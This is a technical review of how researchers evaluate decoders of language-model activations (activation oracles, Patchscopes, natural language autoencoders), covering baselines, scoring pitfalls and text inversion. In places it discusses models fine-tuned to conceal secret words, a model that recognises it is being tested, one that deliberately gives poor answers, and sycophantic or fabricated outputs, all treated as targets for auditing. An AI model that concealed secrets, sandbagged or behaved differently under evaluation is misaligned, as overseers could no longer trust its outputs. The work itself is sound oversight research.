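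How strict the test is depends on which activations the auditor swaps. If the auditor swaps activations between medical and gardening conversations, a decoder can pass by recognising the topic. Swapping only among medical conversations prevents this. The auditor also has to keep activations from the same conversation together when shuffling, since they aren't independent evidence.

### When any of several tries can count

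Many published scores allow a decoder more than one attempt. If each of K independent attempts contains the right answer by luck with probability q, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^K

With 32 attempts and a 2% chance each, this is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. The null rises quickly with the number of attempts:

| Luck per attempt | 5 attempts | 32 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
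| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 80.6% | 92.3% |

Patchscopes evaluations often make one attempt per layer of the decoder and accept a match in any of them, which means 32 attempts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Li and colleagues tested whether lucky guesses could explain the Patchscopes scores of 24% for favourite sports and 27% for favourite board games. They prompted an ordinary Llama 3 model 32 times per question without any activations and applied the same rule. It scored 19% on both. The gaps of 5 and 8 points may be due to the ordinary model being wordier, as it often hadn't reached an answer by the 20-token limit. Both methods scored 0% or 1% on foods and drinks, where the range of possible answers is much wider.

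Patchscopes scored much lower when it had only one attempt at each question. On six sets of factual questions, such as which sport an athlete plays, it scored between 21% and 73% under the any-layer rule. When Li and colleagues took the activation from one fixed layer and inserted it at one fixed layer, the scores were between 6% and 16%. Luck may not explain the whole difference, because some layers work better than others and the fixed choice may have been a poor one. But a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of 32 outputs to believe.

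The formula is useful as a warning, but researchers should measure the null instead of calculating it, because attempts by the same model aren't independent. A model that outputs "football" once will probably output it again. In the test without activations, a single attempt named the right sport 3% of the time. Thirty-two independent attempts at that rate would succeed 62% of the time, far above the 19% that Li and colleagues measured, although the two runs may have used different versions of Llama 3.

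Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an "any of 50" rule to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. They chose 50 random tokens from its responses in each transcript, had the NLA describe each activation, and marked the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model flagged any of the 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. If the other 3% had all been false alarms, checking 50 descriptions per transcript would have flagged about 78% of transcripts by mistake.

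Their control shows that the true rate was much lower. Under the same rule, the grader flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the flags may have been correct. The researchers treated 4% as an approximate noise floor and reported that 10 of 16 evaluations exceeded 5%. But the floor is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 50 runs from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation at 40% is clearly above the floor, but one at 6% is not. The researchers call the choice of 50 tokens arbitrary and recommend using the numbers only to compare one evaluation or condition with another.

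Blasi Núñez and colleagues report two scores: the share of all descriptions that contain the secret word, and the share of activations for which at least one of four descriptions contains it. They interpret the second score as the success rate of an auditor who inspects all four descriptions. This interpretation holds only if the auditor can tell the right word from the wrong ones.

Repeated attempts do no harm if researchers report the proportion that succeed. To test whether NLAs could reveal that a model had fabricated a result, Bazzani and Mossing took 48 descriptions of each fabricated passage and reported the share that indicated fabrication. For honest transcripts, the share was about 1%. If they had counted a transcript as fabricated whenever at least one of 48 descriptions indicated it, they could have wrongly flagged 38% of the honest transcripts.

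Researchers can also ask an oracle the same question several times and keep only consistent answers. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and kept its answer only if at least eight of the ten matched. This filter kept answers for only 19.4% of the cases, but 94.3% of those were right, compared with 46.6% without the filter. Agreement alone doesn't show that the answer came from the activation, though, because an oracle that always says "No" would also pass the filter.

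### Telling similar texts apart

A decoder that reports only a text's topic will still score better with that text's activation than with an unrelated one. Testing whether it reports more requires pairs of texts that share a topic and most of their words but give different answers to the same question. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) built 658 such pairs. They took texts from 12 datasets, matched each with one that used similar words, and wrote a question whose answer differs between the two texts. One of their examples pairs "Alice lent Bob a book" with "Bob lent Alice a book" and asks who lent the book.

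An NLA describes an activation from each text. A separate language model, the judge, then reads only one description and the question, and gives a probability for each of the two answers. Lek and colleagues define the hard-negative separation as

separation = log [ P(right answer | matched description) / P(right answer | hard-negative description) ]

The matched description comes from the text that the question is about, and the hard-negative description comes from its partner. If both descriptions mention only that someone lent a book, the judge gives the same probability for each and the separation is zero. A positive value means the description contained something specific to its own text. Separation is measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7.

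Across three target models, the separation was 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start and rose to 1.2–2.4 nats within the first few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. This means the matched description made the right answer roughly 2 to 3 times as likely after the warm start, and 3 to 11 times as likely after those steps. An NLA that only named the topic couldn't produce this separation.

The judge can also guess, so Lek and colleagues gave it the questions without any description. It performed at chance on every pair, which means the questions don't give away their own answers. This baseline also lets them split the separation into two parts:

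gain = log [ P(right answer | matched description) / P(right answer | no description) ]

penalty = log [ P(right answer | no description) / P(right answer | hard-negative description) ]

The gain from matched descriptions rose from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49, and the penalty from hard negatives rose from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86. Most of the increase in separation therefore came from the penalty. Lek and colleagues point out that separation can grow because hard negatives become more misleading, as well as because matched descriptions become more useful.

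The logarithm partly causes this imbalance, however. The judge starts at 50%. If two equally good descriptions each lead it to assign 80% to the right answer for their own text, then it assigns only 20% to the right answer about Alice when it sees the description from Bob's text. The gain from the correct description is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47 nats, and the penalty from the wrong one is log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92 nats. Because of the 50% starting point, the gain can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the penalty has no upper limit.

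The gain is the better guide to what a reader learns from one description. A gain of 0.31 to 0.49 nats means the judge typically gave the right answer a probability of about 68–82%, up from 60–67% after the warm start. The descriptions clearly depend on details of the activation, but they often don't settle a question about the text that has two possible answers.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues made a similar contrast using arithmetic on activations. They added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and checked whether an NLA's description of the result contained "queen". Across thousands of such analogies, the target word appeared in 80% to 87% of descriptions, depending on the target model. The NLA might have produced the target by association, since "woman" alone can suggest "queen". So the researchers also had it describe the activation for that word alone,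 and kept only the analogies where the target never appeared. The combined activation still produced the target in 77% to 82% of descriptions. "King" could suggest "queen" too, but descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words contained the target even more often.

One test in AObench gives the oracle activations from the same tokens in two different contexts, and a judge checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. Because the tokens are identical, a change in the answer must come from what the activations carry over from the earlier text. However, both answers could still be wrong. The separation that Lek and colleagues measure is stricter in this respect, because it rises only when the description points to the right answer.

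Neither test shows where the specific information came from. An NLA that copied "Alice lent Bob a book" word for word would pass easily.

### Injecting a known concept

When a decoder does no better than its null, a positive control can show whether it is able to extract any information. Researchers inject a known concept into the activation at different strengths. A working decoder should report the concept, and report it more often as the strength increases.

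Bazzani and Mossing did this with 58 concepts. For each one, they had Claude Opus 4.8 write 64 pairs of passages and used the contrast between them to find a vector v for the concept in the activations of Qwen3-8B, the target model. They added this vector at every position in layer 12 while the model read an unrelated document:

h′ = h + α · m · v

Here v has length one, m is the median length of the layer's activations, and α is the dose. The model then completed its computation, an NLA described the resulting activations, and another language model judged whether the description referred to the concept. The standard score is the share of descriptions judged to refer to the concept at α = 1, averaged over the concepts and 48 documents.

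The researchers also checked whether the injection worked. They excluded xylophones because adding the xylophone vector didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones. Keeping it would have penalized the NLA for failing to report a concept that may never have been in the activation. Some descriptions will mention a common concept by accident, so the same procedure at a dose of zero provides the baseline.

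The standard NLA reads layer 24, but in this control it reported the injected concept more reliably when the researchers gave it activations from layer 12 or 18, which it had never trained on. An NLA that reads many layers at once did better, though Bazzani and Mossing note that this isn't surprising when the injection is at layer 12. Rewarding an NLA for true claims and penalising it for false ones made its claims about the text more accurate, and its other scores held up, but the NLA reported injected concepts less often.

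A dose of α = 1 is large, because the added vector is as long as a typical activation. An NLA that detects a concept at this dose might still miss one that contributes only a small part of an activation, as most concepts presumably do, so results at lower doses are more informative about ordinary use. An injected concept is also simpler than most of what auditors look for. For example, naming xylophones is easier than reporting that the target model has inferred a danger from the combination of two drug names.

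Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the same idea to a more complex property. They pushed Claude Opus 4.6's activations towards or away from the model's representation of being tested, with each push a tenth as long as a typical activation. On all six evaluations they tried, the NLA's descriptions mentioned a test more often after a push towards this representation and less often after a push away. This held even for evaluations in which the model never wrote that it suspected a test. If the verbalizer had mentioned testing regardless of the activation, these mentions wouldn't have risen and fallen with the pushes.

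### Yes/no answers and the wording of questions

Some decoders look worse than they are because of how researchers score them. For the Qwen-based oracle that was right only 50% of the time on sycophancy because it tended to answer "No", the AUC was 0.83. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a simple interpretation:

AUC = P(a random positive case scores higher than a random negative case)

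AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic reply scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counted as half. The score here is the strength of "Yes" minus the strength of "No" before the oracle picks a word. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 30% for every sycophantic reply and 10% for every ordinary one. It always answers "No", so its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%, but its AUC is a perfect 1.

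Bauer and colleagues therefore attribute earlier reports of near-chance performance largely to this bias, and recommend AUC for yes/no questions. They also found that AUC changes less than accuracy when the question is reworded. But a good AUC doesn't help an auditor who reads only a single "No". To use the signal, the auditor needs the probabilities and a cut-off chosen on separate cases with known answers. AUC also needs its own null baseline, because 0.5 can be too low. If sycophantic replies tend to be about different topics from ordinary ones, an oracle can rank them well by topic alone.

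The wording of a question can change scores about as much as a real improvement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw shifts of about 10% in several tests, including one on a model that deliberately gave poor answers to unsafe requests. The question "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" supplies the reason that "Why did the assistant answer with this?" leaves open.

Li and colleagues tried four harmless rewordings of each factual question. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.4 points for the LatentQA decoder and 1.4 points for Patchscopes, and by as much as 60% for one wording of a question about the origin of foods. The food-origin set has only 36 examples, so the largest drop may be partly noise. Accuracy fell further when the researchers added a wrong answer to the question, for example by saying that a country's currency "must be" some other currency. The decoder then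 sometimes repeated the wrong answer instead of its earlier one.

Trying several wordings of the question and reporting only the best one inflates the score, as other kinds of repeated attempts do. If ten wordings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will be almost 8 points too high on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing one wording in advance or reporting the results for every wording. Each wording also needs its own null score, because a question that hints at the answer raises the score with or without the activation.

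Smaller scoring choices can matter too. In one test by Li and colleagues, where the right answers were invented words, Patchscopes scored slightly above zero only because an answer matched part of a longer word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues prevent this by requiring a whole-word match, so that "dancer" doesn't count as "dance". Scores can also change with how the evaluation is run. When Li and colleagues ran their Patchscopes evaluation in sequence instead of in parallel on separate processors, the average score rose from 38% to 49%. That change is larger than many of the differences between methods that such tests are meant to detect.

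## Does the decoder report more than the input text already shows?

A decoder can beat every null model and still give an auditor no information beyond the input text. Null models test whether the output depends on the activation, but an activation also contains much of the text that produced it. In text inversion, a decoder recovers some of that text and answers from it, as anyone with the text could. Given noise or an activation from another conversation, it recovers the wrong words or none at all, so it does badly. Its real score is therefore well above its null score, and it can also pass a hard-negative test.

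The auditor in the warfarin example already has the conversation, so the decoder also has to answer better than a reader who has the text but no activations. If an ordinary language model can answer the auditor's question from the conversation, a correct answer from the decoder doesn't show that it used information beyond the text.

### How much text an activation contains

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never give the same activation. For any two prompts s and s′,

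s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s) ≠ r(s′), with probability one

where r(s) is the model's final activation at the last token. The proof treats the model as a smooth function of its weights. Two prompts can then share an activation only for a vanishingly small set of weights, and random initialisation followed by ordinary training avoids that set. Someone could still build an exception on purpose, for example by giving two words the same embedding. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

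They then used this property to recover prompts exactly. Their algorithm needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer:

1. At the first position, run the model on possible tokens until one gives the recorded activation.
2. Keep that token and search for the second one in the same way.
3. Continue to the end of the text.

This works because the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. A single activation also identifies its whole prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding that prompt efficiently to future work, and two activations can be too similar for a decoder to distinguish. The theorem therefore doesn't show that decoders invert text, but it does rule out the objection that they can't because the model has discarded its input by the middle layers.

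### Answering benchmark questions without activations

Li and colleagues tested whether six common benchmark tasks require activations. In each task, a text mentions a subject and a question asks for a fact about it, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A decoder receives the question and the target model's activations for the text. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the question and the text itself. A response counted as correct if the right answer appeared in its first 20 tokens.

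In a second experiment, they tested whether the input text can be recovered from activations well enough to explain the decoders' scores. They trained a separate model, called an inverter, on 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset to reconstruct a text from the target model's activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama 3 model then answered the benchmark questions from the reconstructed text, without access to the activations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both experiments, with Llama 3 as the target model.

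| Task | Original text | LatentQA decoder | Text rebuilt from all activations | Patchscopes | Text rebuilt from one activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 82 | 79 | 82 | 31 | 44 |
| Food's country of origin | 58 | 45 | 59 | 21 | 25 |
| Athlete's position | 59 | 66 | 58 | 41 | 21 |
| Athlete's sport | 76 | 84 | 76 | 73 | 49 |
| Product's company | 67 | 67 | 68 | 32 | 39 |
| Star's constellation | 43 | 41 | 42 | 28 | 5 |
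| Average | 64 | 64 | 64 | 38 | 31 |

The model given only the original text matched the LatentQA decoder on average and beat Patchscopes on every task, even though Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each question. With Ministral, another 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 68% from the text alone, 61% for the LatentQA decoder and 27% for Patchscopes.

When the inverter had all the activations, which the LatentQA decoder also receives, the rebuilt text scored within one point of the original text on all six tasks. The text rebuilt from a single activation was much less accurate, but answers based on it still beat Patchscopes on five of the six tasks when Patchscopes had only one attempt, and came within a point of it on the sixth.

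These benchmarks therefore can't show that a decoder has found anything beyond the input. A high score shows only that information about the subject was still present at the layer under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests they use to track an NLA's progress during training, so they use the tests only to compare NLAs with one another.

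The experiments don't show how the decoders reach their answers. A decoder that finds "yen" in the activations for a text about Japan would get the same score as one that recovers only "Japan" and supplies the currency itself. The LatentQA decoder may use more than the text, because it did significantly better than the text-only model on both athlete tasks. The 20-token limit could explain this if the text-only model was slow to reach its answer. But when Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 to answer the LatentQA questions from text, it named the right sport from the rebuilt text only 39% of the time, compared with 76% for the untrained model, so practice with short answers doesn't obviously explain the decoder's lead. Another possible explanation is that the target model has already linked the athlete to a sport by its middle layers.

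### Keeping the text the same and changing the weights

To rule out text inversion, researchers need questions whose answers aren't in the text. Information theory helps to identify them. If Y is a fact that the text settles, then

I(Y; description) ≤ I(Y; activation) ≤ I(Y; text)

The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that the description can't contain more information about Y than the text does, assuming the weights are independent of the particular conversation. The target model computes the activation from the text, the verbalizer computes the description from the activation, and neither step can add information about Y.

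However, activations can add information about the model's weights. Anyone who knew the weights and had enough computing power could calculate every activation from the text. An auditor who doesn't know what the model learned in training can't do this, so the activations may reveal something the text doesn't, such as a secret the model learned in fine-tuning.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a decoder can report information that is absent from the input text. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four base models to conceal a secret word, which was "moon", "ship" or "snow". All the copies received the same four prompts, which asked for the secret and contained none of the three words. An NLA trained on the base model then described the activations from each copy.

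The descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of prompt positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain the difference, because the text was identical. A tendency to mention the moon can't explain it either, because that would have affected all three copies equally. The result also agrees with Karvonen and colleagues' earlier finding that activation oracles can name secret words that appear nowhere in the prompt.

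However, a secret word may be unusually easy to find. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda point to evidence that this kind of fine-tuning adds a similar vector to many of a model's activations. The decoder then has many chances to detect one strong signal. An inference that the target model makes once, about one user, could produce a much weaker signal.

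### Asking about text that doesn't exist yet

An auditor often has only one model and wants to know what it is about to do. Bauer and colleagues designed training questions for activation oracles with this in mind. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's chain of thought, the reasoning that model writes before its answer, into two parts and write a question about the second. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that text. For example, a question might ask which method the target model will try next.

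Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the oracle's chance-adjusted score on AObench from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change to the training. The better score doesn't prove that the new oracle avoids text inversion, because the rest of a chain of thought is often predictable from its beginning, and only Sonnet's judgement kept predictable questions out. Some questions may also have no answer in the activations, because the target model hadn't yet determined its next step.

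In one AObench test, the oracle has to predict which answer the target model would give to a multiple-choice question if someone interrupted its reasoning. In another, it has to detect that the model is about to revise its reasoning. An oracle could pass other tests through text inversion. For example, it could identify the subject of a problem by recovering a few words of the text. Because the average score combines both kinds of test, it doesn't measure how much an oracle finds beyond the text.

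A more direct check is to train a twin of the oracle that receives the preceding text instead of the activations. The comparison is demanding because the twin starts as a copy of the target model and can recompute the same activations as it reads. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and the twin performed about as well as the oracle, but they don't consider the run reliable enough to be strong evidence. If the result held up on all tasks, an oracle would offer no advantage over reading the text for monitoring a model, but they would still use oracles to find out whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, or to audit a model that differs from the decoder.

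### When a model's activations reveal more than its answers

Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that a model picks up from a text but can't report when asked. They chose three attributes that could help a model predict the next word, but that a chatbot has probably had little training in reporting:

- the age group of a blog's author, from 901 posts and three age groups;
- the period in which someone wrote a passage of prose, from 996 excerpts and three periods between 1700 and 1920;
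- the native language of a person writing in English, from 849 essays and nine languages.

The test excluded texts that stated or directly implied the answer. Qwen3-8B, the target model, was then asked to name the attribute using 32 differently worded prompts. It read either the original text or only NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random positions in that text. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read the descriptions. Because the same model answered in both conditions, the difference must come from what it read.

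The advantage disappears when a more capable model reads the text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the original text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with the descriptions, so the evidence was already in the text and Qwen had not used it.

This result is consistent with the inequality for descriptions, activations and text. A description can't contain more information about the author than the text does, but *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that a reader with limited computing ability may find the same fact easier to use in another form. For example, if a description mentions old-fashioned spelling, the reader doesn't have to spot it in the text.

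Whether the descriptions conveyed privileged information depends on the definition of "privileged". Li and colleagues count information as privileged if prompting the target model can't reveal it. The descriptions meet that definition as far as 32 prompts can establish, though another prompt or a little fine-tuning might still get the answer out of Qwen. If "privileged" instead means that no reader could find the information in the text, the result with Opus shows that the descriptions don't qualify.

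An auditor who only wants to know a writer's native language should give the essay to the stronger model, Opus. But Opus's answer doesn't show whether Qwen has inferred the language, because Opus may detect things that Qwen never represents. And when the target is the most capable model available, there is no stronger model to use. Bazzani and Mossing warn that their three tests won't suit models as capable as Opus 4.8, which can report these attributes when asked. Researchers would have to find other attributes that such a model uses but can't report.

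The experiment also doesn't establish that Qwen made the inference, because the verbalizer might have recovered phrases from an essay and worked out the writer's native language itself. During its warm start, the verbalizer was trained on notes by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, about which features of a text matter most for predicting the next word. This could have taught it to comment on a writer's background. The comparison was also uneven because Qwen received eight descriptions per position, or 32 to 64 per text. Researchers could check both explanations by training a copy of Qwen on the same notes, with the text as input, and having it write the same number of descriptions. If Qwen did as well with the copy's descriptions, the advantage would come from practice in writing descriptions and not from the activations.

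### Activation oracles on safety tasks

Jakkli and colleagues give the most detailed account of using activation oracles to answer questions a safety researcher might ask. They mostly used Qwen3-32B as the target model, with the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues released for it. Many of the oracle's answers were too vague to check. When the team asked it about the model's reasoning at 77 points, a judge classed 49.4% of the responses as generic. A typical generic response was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of most attempts at a maths problem.

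The team also designed three tasks on which text inversion wouldn't help, and the oracle did poorly on all of them.

One task was to predict the result of a calculation just before the target model wrote it. The oracle kept answering "10" or "12", even when the right answer was 138 or −8,369. The researchers add that the right number might have ranked high among the oracle's other candidates, but they didn't check.

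In the sycophancy task, a hint about the user's preference led the target model to change its answer, and the model justified the new answer in its chain of thought without mentioning the user. The oracle had to distinguish these responses from ones written without the hint. Its AUC was 0.60 when it received activations from the whole response, and lower at most other positions. A probe reached 0.77, but this is probably too high because the probe was tested on its own training data.

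The last task used logic and maths problems with missing information. The researchers took neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's work on a complete problem and inserted them into its work on the incomplete version. The tokens in these phrases were then identical in both versions, but the model couldn't solve the incomplete one. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it almost never identified what was missing. This is strong evidence that the oracle relied on the words, provided that the activations over such short phrases contained any sign that information was missing, which the researchers didn't test separately.

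The researchers also asked the oracle why a model was about to backtrack, that is, to question or abandon a line of reasoning. It gave a correct and specific reason in about 10% of 2,300 cases. They then removed every case in which a language model could give the reason from the preceding text alone, which left about 5%. This filter may be too strict, since an oracle can read a reason from the activations even if the reason also appears in the text.

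An editing experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers edited the reasoning before a backtrack to give the model a different reason to stop, but kept the tokens whose activations the oracle received the same. In one example, the model originally checked 17 × 23 with an algebraic identity, and in the edited version it checked only the last digit. The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases. In all eight, the answer repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. Attention had carried the keyword forward, so the oracle did get it from the activations, but an auditor could have found it by reading the previous line.

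On topics that Chinese models censor, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 attempts. An ordinary Qwen model given only the transcript also detected it in 5, and the oracle given no activations detected it in 7.

The oracle did better in a few settings. When the team nudged the target model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle's answers mentioned the sea and adventure, while a language model given the target's output reported nothing unusual. The text barely changed, so text inversion is an unlikely explanation. The oracle also chose the right type of backtracking from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the same few tokens, but there were only 15 questions, so the difference is three answers.

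### Replies to the criticism

Bauer and colleagues argue that the scoring made oracles look worse than they are, because Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No". This can't explain the sycophancy result, because its score of 0.60 is an AUC, which an overall tendency to answer "No" doesn't lower. The small sample is a better explanation for the gap between 0.60 and the 0.83 that Bauer and colleagues measured on a similar task. Jakkli and colleagues describe a test set of ten prompts with the hint and ten without, which gives an AUC of 0.60 a margin of error of about 0.25 in either direction. The result is therefore compatible with both chance and 0.83.

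Another reply is that the oracle received too few activations. In the backtracking tests, Jakkli and colleagues typically gave it activations from about five tokens. Bauer and colleagues varied the number in a backtracking test on Qwen3-8B and scored the answers out of 5. The original oracle's score rose from 1.26 with one activation to 1.54 with 5, 1.94 with 20 and 2.10 with 50. With 20 activations it matched an ordinary Qwen3-8B that had the full text, and with 50 it did better.

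This is a fair objection to judging oracles on a handful of activations. But 50 activations also contain more recoverable text than one, so the rise alone doesn't show that the oracle was reading the model's reasons. The lead over the text-only model is more informative, although only the oracle was specially trained to answer such questions. A score of 2.10 out of 5 is also low. The critical study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), calls the limitations fixable in its conference abstract, and recommends tasks that control for text inversion and a run without activations as standard checks for future oracles.

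Defenders of NLAs instead argue that the descriptions are too short to copy a long context. Bazzani and Mossing measured the copying and found that descriptions from their standard NLA shared an average of 2.8 consecutive tokens with the source text. When they trained an NLA to describe 12 neighbouring activations at once, the average rose to 11.2.

A verbalizer can also earn much of the training reward by quoting the most recent words of the text. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA that read 12 activations. The length limit prevents the verbalizer from copying a whole conversation, but an auditor's question may depend on a single sentence. In the warfarin example, "the leaflet says to report any bleeding" would fit into any NLA description, and a count of copied tokens wouldn't detect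 a paraphrase of it.

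## Whose knowledge is in the answer, the target model's or the decoder's?

A decoder that mentions bleeding risk may have read it from the activation, or it may have recovered only the name "warfarin" and added the risk from its own knowledge. Null models can't distinguish these two cases. To find out which model supplied the answer, researchers need facts that one model has learned and the other hasn't. They usually have to create this difference by fine-tuning one of the models on invented facts.

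### Four combinations of knowledge

Suppose the auditor invents a drug called ormivane, which turns fingernails blue, and writes leaflets about it. The auditor can train the target model on the leaflets, or the decoder, or both, or neither. The target then reads a message from someone who takes ormivane, and the auditor asks the decoder which side effect the target expects. A faithful decoder, one that reports only what the target's activations contain, should score as follows:

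| | Decoder hasn't learned the fact | Decoder has learned the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Target has learned the fact** | High | High |
| **Target hasn't learned the fact** | Chance | Chance |

A faithful decoder's score depends only on what the target has learned. A decoder that recovers the drug's name and answers from its own memory scores high whenever it has learned the fact and at chance otherwise.

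Let s(T, D) be the score, where T is 1 if the target has learned the fact and 0 if it hasn't, and D is the same for the decoder. Two differences then measure where the answers come from:

target's contribution = s(1, D) − s(0, D)

decoder's contribution = s(T, 1) − s(T, 0)

A faithful decoder gets the knowledge in its answers from the target model and adds none of its own. Tests on ordinary facts, such as a country's currency, can't measure how much each model contributes, because both have learned the facts and any competent decoder scores high.

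### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues built a dataset called PersonaQA to create this difference in knowledge. It describes 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. The dataset has three versions:

| Version | Example name | Country | Favourite sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz | Pakistan | Cricket |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz | France | Skiing |
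| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna | Veloria | Zephyrball |

In the original version, the facts fit the stereotype that the name suggests. The shuffled version assigns the same facts at random, and the fantasy version uses made-up words for the names and most of the facts.

For each version, the researchers had two language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person, about 36,000 texts in all, and fine-tuned a Llama 3 target model on them. The target then read only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the decoder had to complete a phrase such as "The favorite sport of". The decoders had seen none of the biographies. For comparison, an ordinary model answered from the name alone. These are the average scores over the six attributes, in per cent:

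| Version | Name only, no activations | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 33 | 23 |
| Shuffled | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The LatentQA decoder named the right country 72% of the time on the original version, but only 3% of the time on the shuffled version, which removes the link between names and facts. Its score on the original version therefore doesn't show that it read the country from the activations. Patchscopes had a higher average on the shuffled version, mainly because of sports and board games, where its 32 attempts per question make lucky matches likely.

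The researchers then scored the decoders' answers about the shuffled target against the original facts. The LatentQA decoder gave the stereotypical country in 94% of cases, although the target had learned a different one. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoder was answering from its own knowledge. But the target also began as Llama 3, and learning a few facts about Mohammad Aziz wouldn't erase what it knew about names like his, so its activations may still have linked him to Pakistan, and the decoder may have read them correctly.

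The fantasy version avoids this problem, because neither model has any earlier associations with Gravos Brixuna. Both decoders scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned many of the facts. The target's accuracy at completing sentences about these people ranged from 50% for board games to 92% for music genres, while an untrained copy scored zero.

### When the decoder has learned the invented world

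In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave the decoder the missing knowledge. They made a larger fantasy set with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, and trained the target model on all 200 people. They trained the decoder on 160 of them before its usual LatentQA fine-tuning, then tested it on the other 40. The decoder's training data therefore included the invented foods and sports, but not the preferences of the people in the test.

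Finally, the researchers had the same decoder read activations from an ordinary Llama 3 that had learned nothing about the invented world. Together with the zeros from the smaller set, this fills three of the four cells:

| | Decoder hasn't learned the invented world | Decoder has learned it |
|---|---|---|
| **Target has learned it** | LatentQA 0%, Patchscopes 0% | LatentQA 24%, Patchscopes 35% |
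| **Target hasn't learned it** | Not reported | LatentQA 27%, Patchscopes 37% |

The decoders scored zero when they lacked the vocabulary and 24% or 35% once they had it, but the bottom row shows that they scored just as high when the target lacked the knowledge being tested. Without that row, one might conclude that the decoders could read the target's knowledge as soon as they had words for it. By the formula above, the target contributed −3 points for the LatentQA decoder and −2 for Patchscopes, when its contribution should have been large and positive. An auditor would have received equally specific answers about people's favourite drinks from a target that had never encountered those people or drinks.

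Another test in the paper lacks this comparison. Patchscopes had to describe people from the shuffled version, using activations from the first ten layers. It was right 2% to 3% of the time when only the target model had learned the facts, and 19% to 35% of the time when both models had. The researchers plausibly attribute the difference to the decoder's knowledge, but they report no run in which only the decoder had learned the facts, so we can't tell how much the target contributed.

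### Were the facts readable in the first place?

The fantasy results are good evidence that the 24% and 35% don't measure the target's knowledge, but weaker evidence that decoders can't read that knowledge at all.

A decoder that has to give an answer will sometimes guess correctly even when the target has learned nothing, so Li and colleagues are too strict in arguing that a faithful decoder should then score zero. With ten equally common answers, guessing would be right 10% of the time, and it could be right more often if some answers were more common. The LatentQA decoder gives a cleaner comparison than Patchscopes because it answers only once. Li and colleagues don't report how well a decoder would do by always giving the most common answer, which would show how much of the 24% and 27% is guessing.

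The test is also small, with only 240 answers from forty people with six attributes each. If both conditions had that many answers, the difference between 24% and 27% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the target could have contributed up to about 5 points without the experiment detecting it.

The researchers also trained a linear probe to predict each attribute from the activation at the end of the name. It averaged 25%, about the same as the LatentQA decoder. This low score suggests that the facts weren't easy to read at that point, but it doesn't prove that they were absent, because the probe had only 160 people to learn from and 4,096 numbers per activation. The score also doesn't prove that any facts were present, since a probe can do better than 10% by learning which answers are common. The researchers could check this by training the same probe on randomly reassigned answers.

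The facts might have been absent because a model doesn't need to recall Gravos Brixuna's favourite sport to continue "My name is Gravos Brixuna". It may retrieve that fact only when a question calls for it, in which case a decoder that reads the name's activation can't find it there. In the larger set, the target model often lacked the facts about countries altogether, since it could complete only 20% of the sentences about them.

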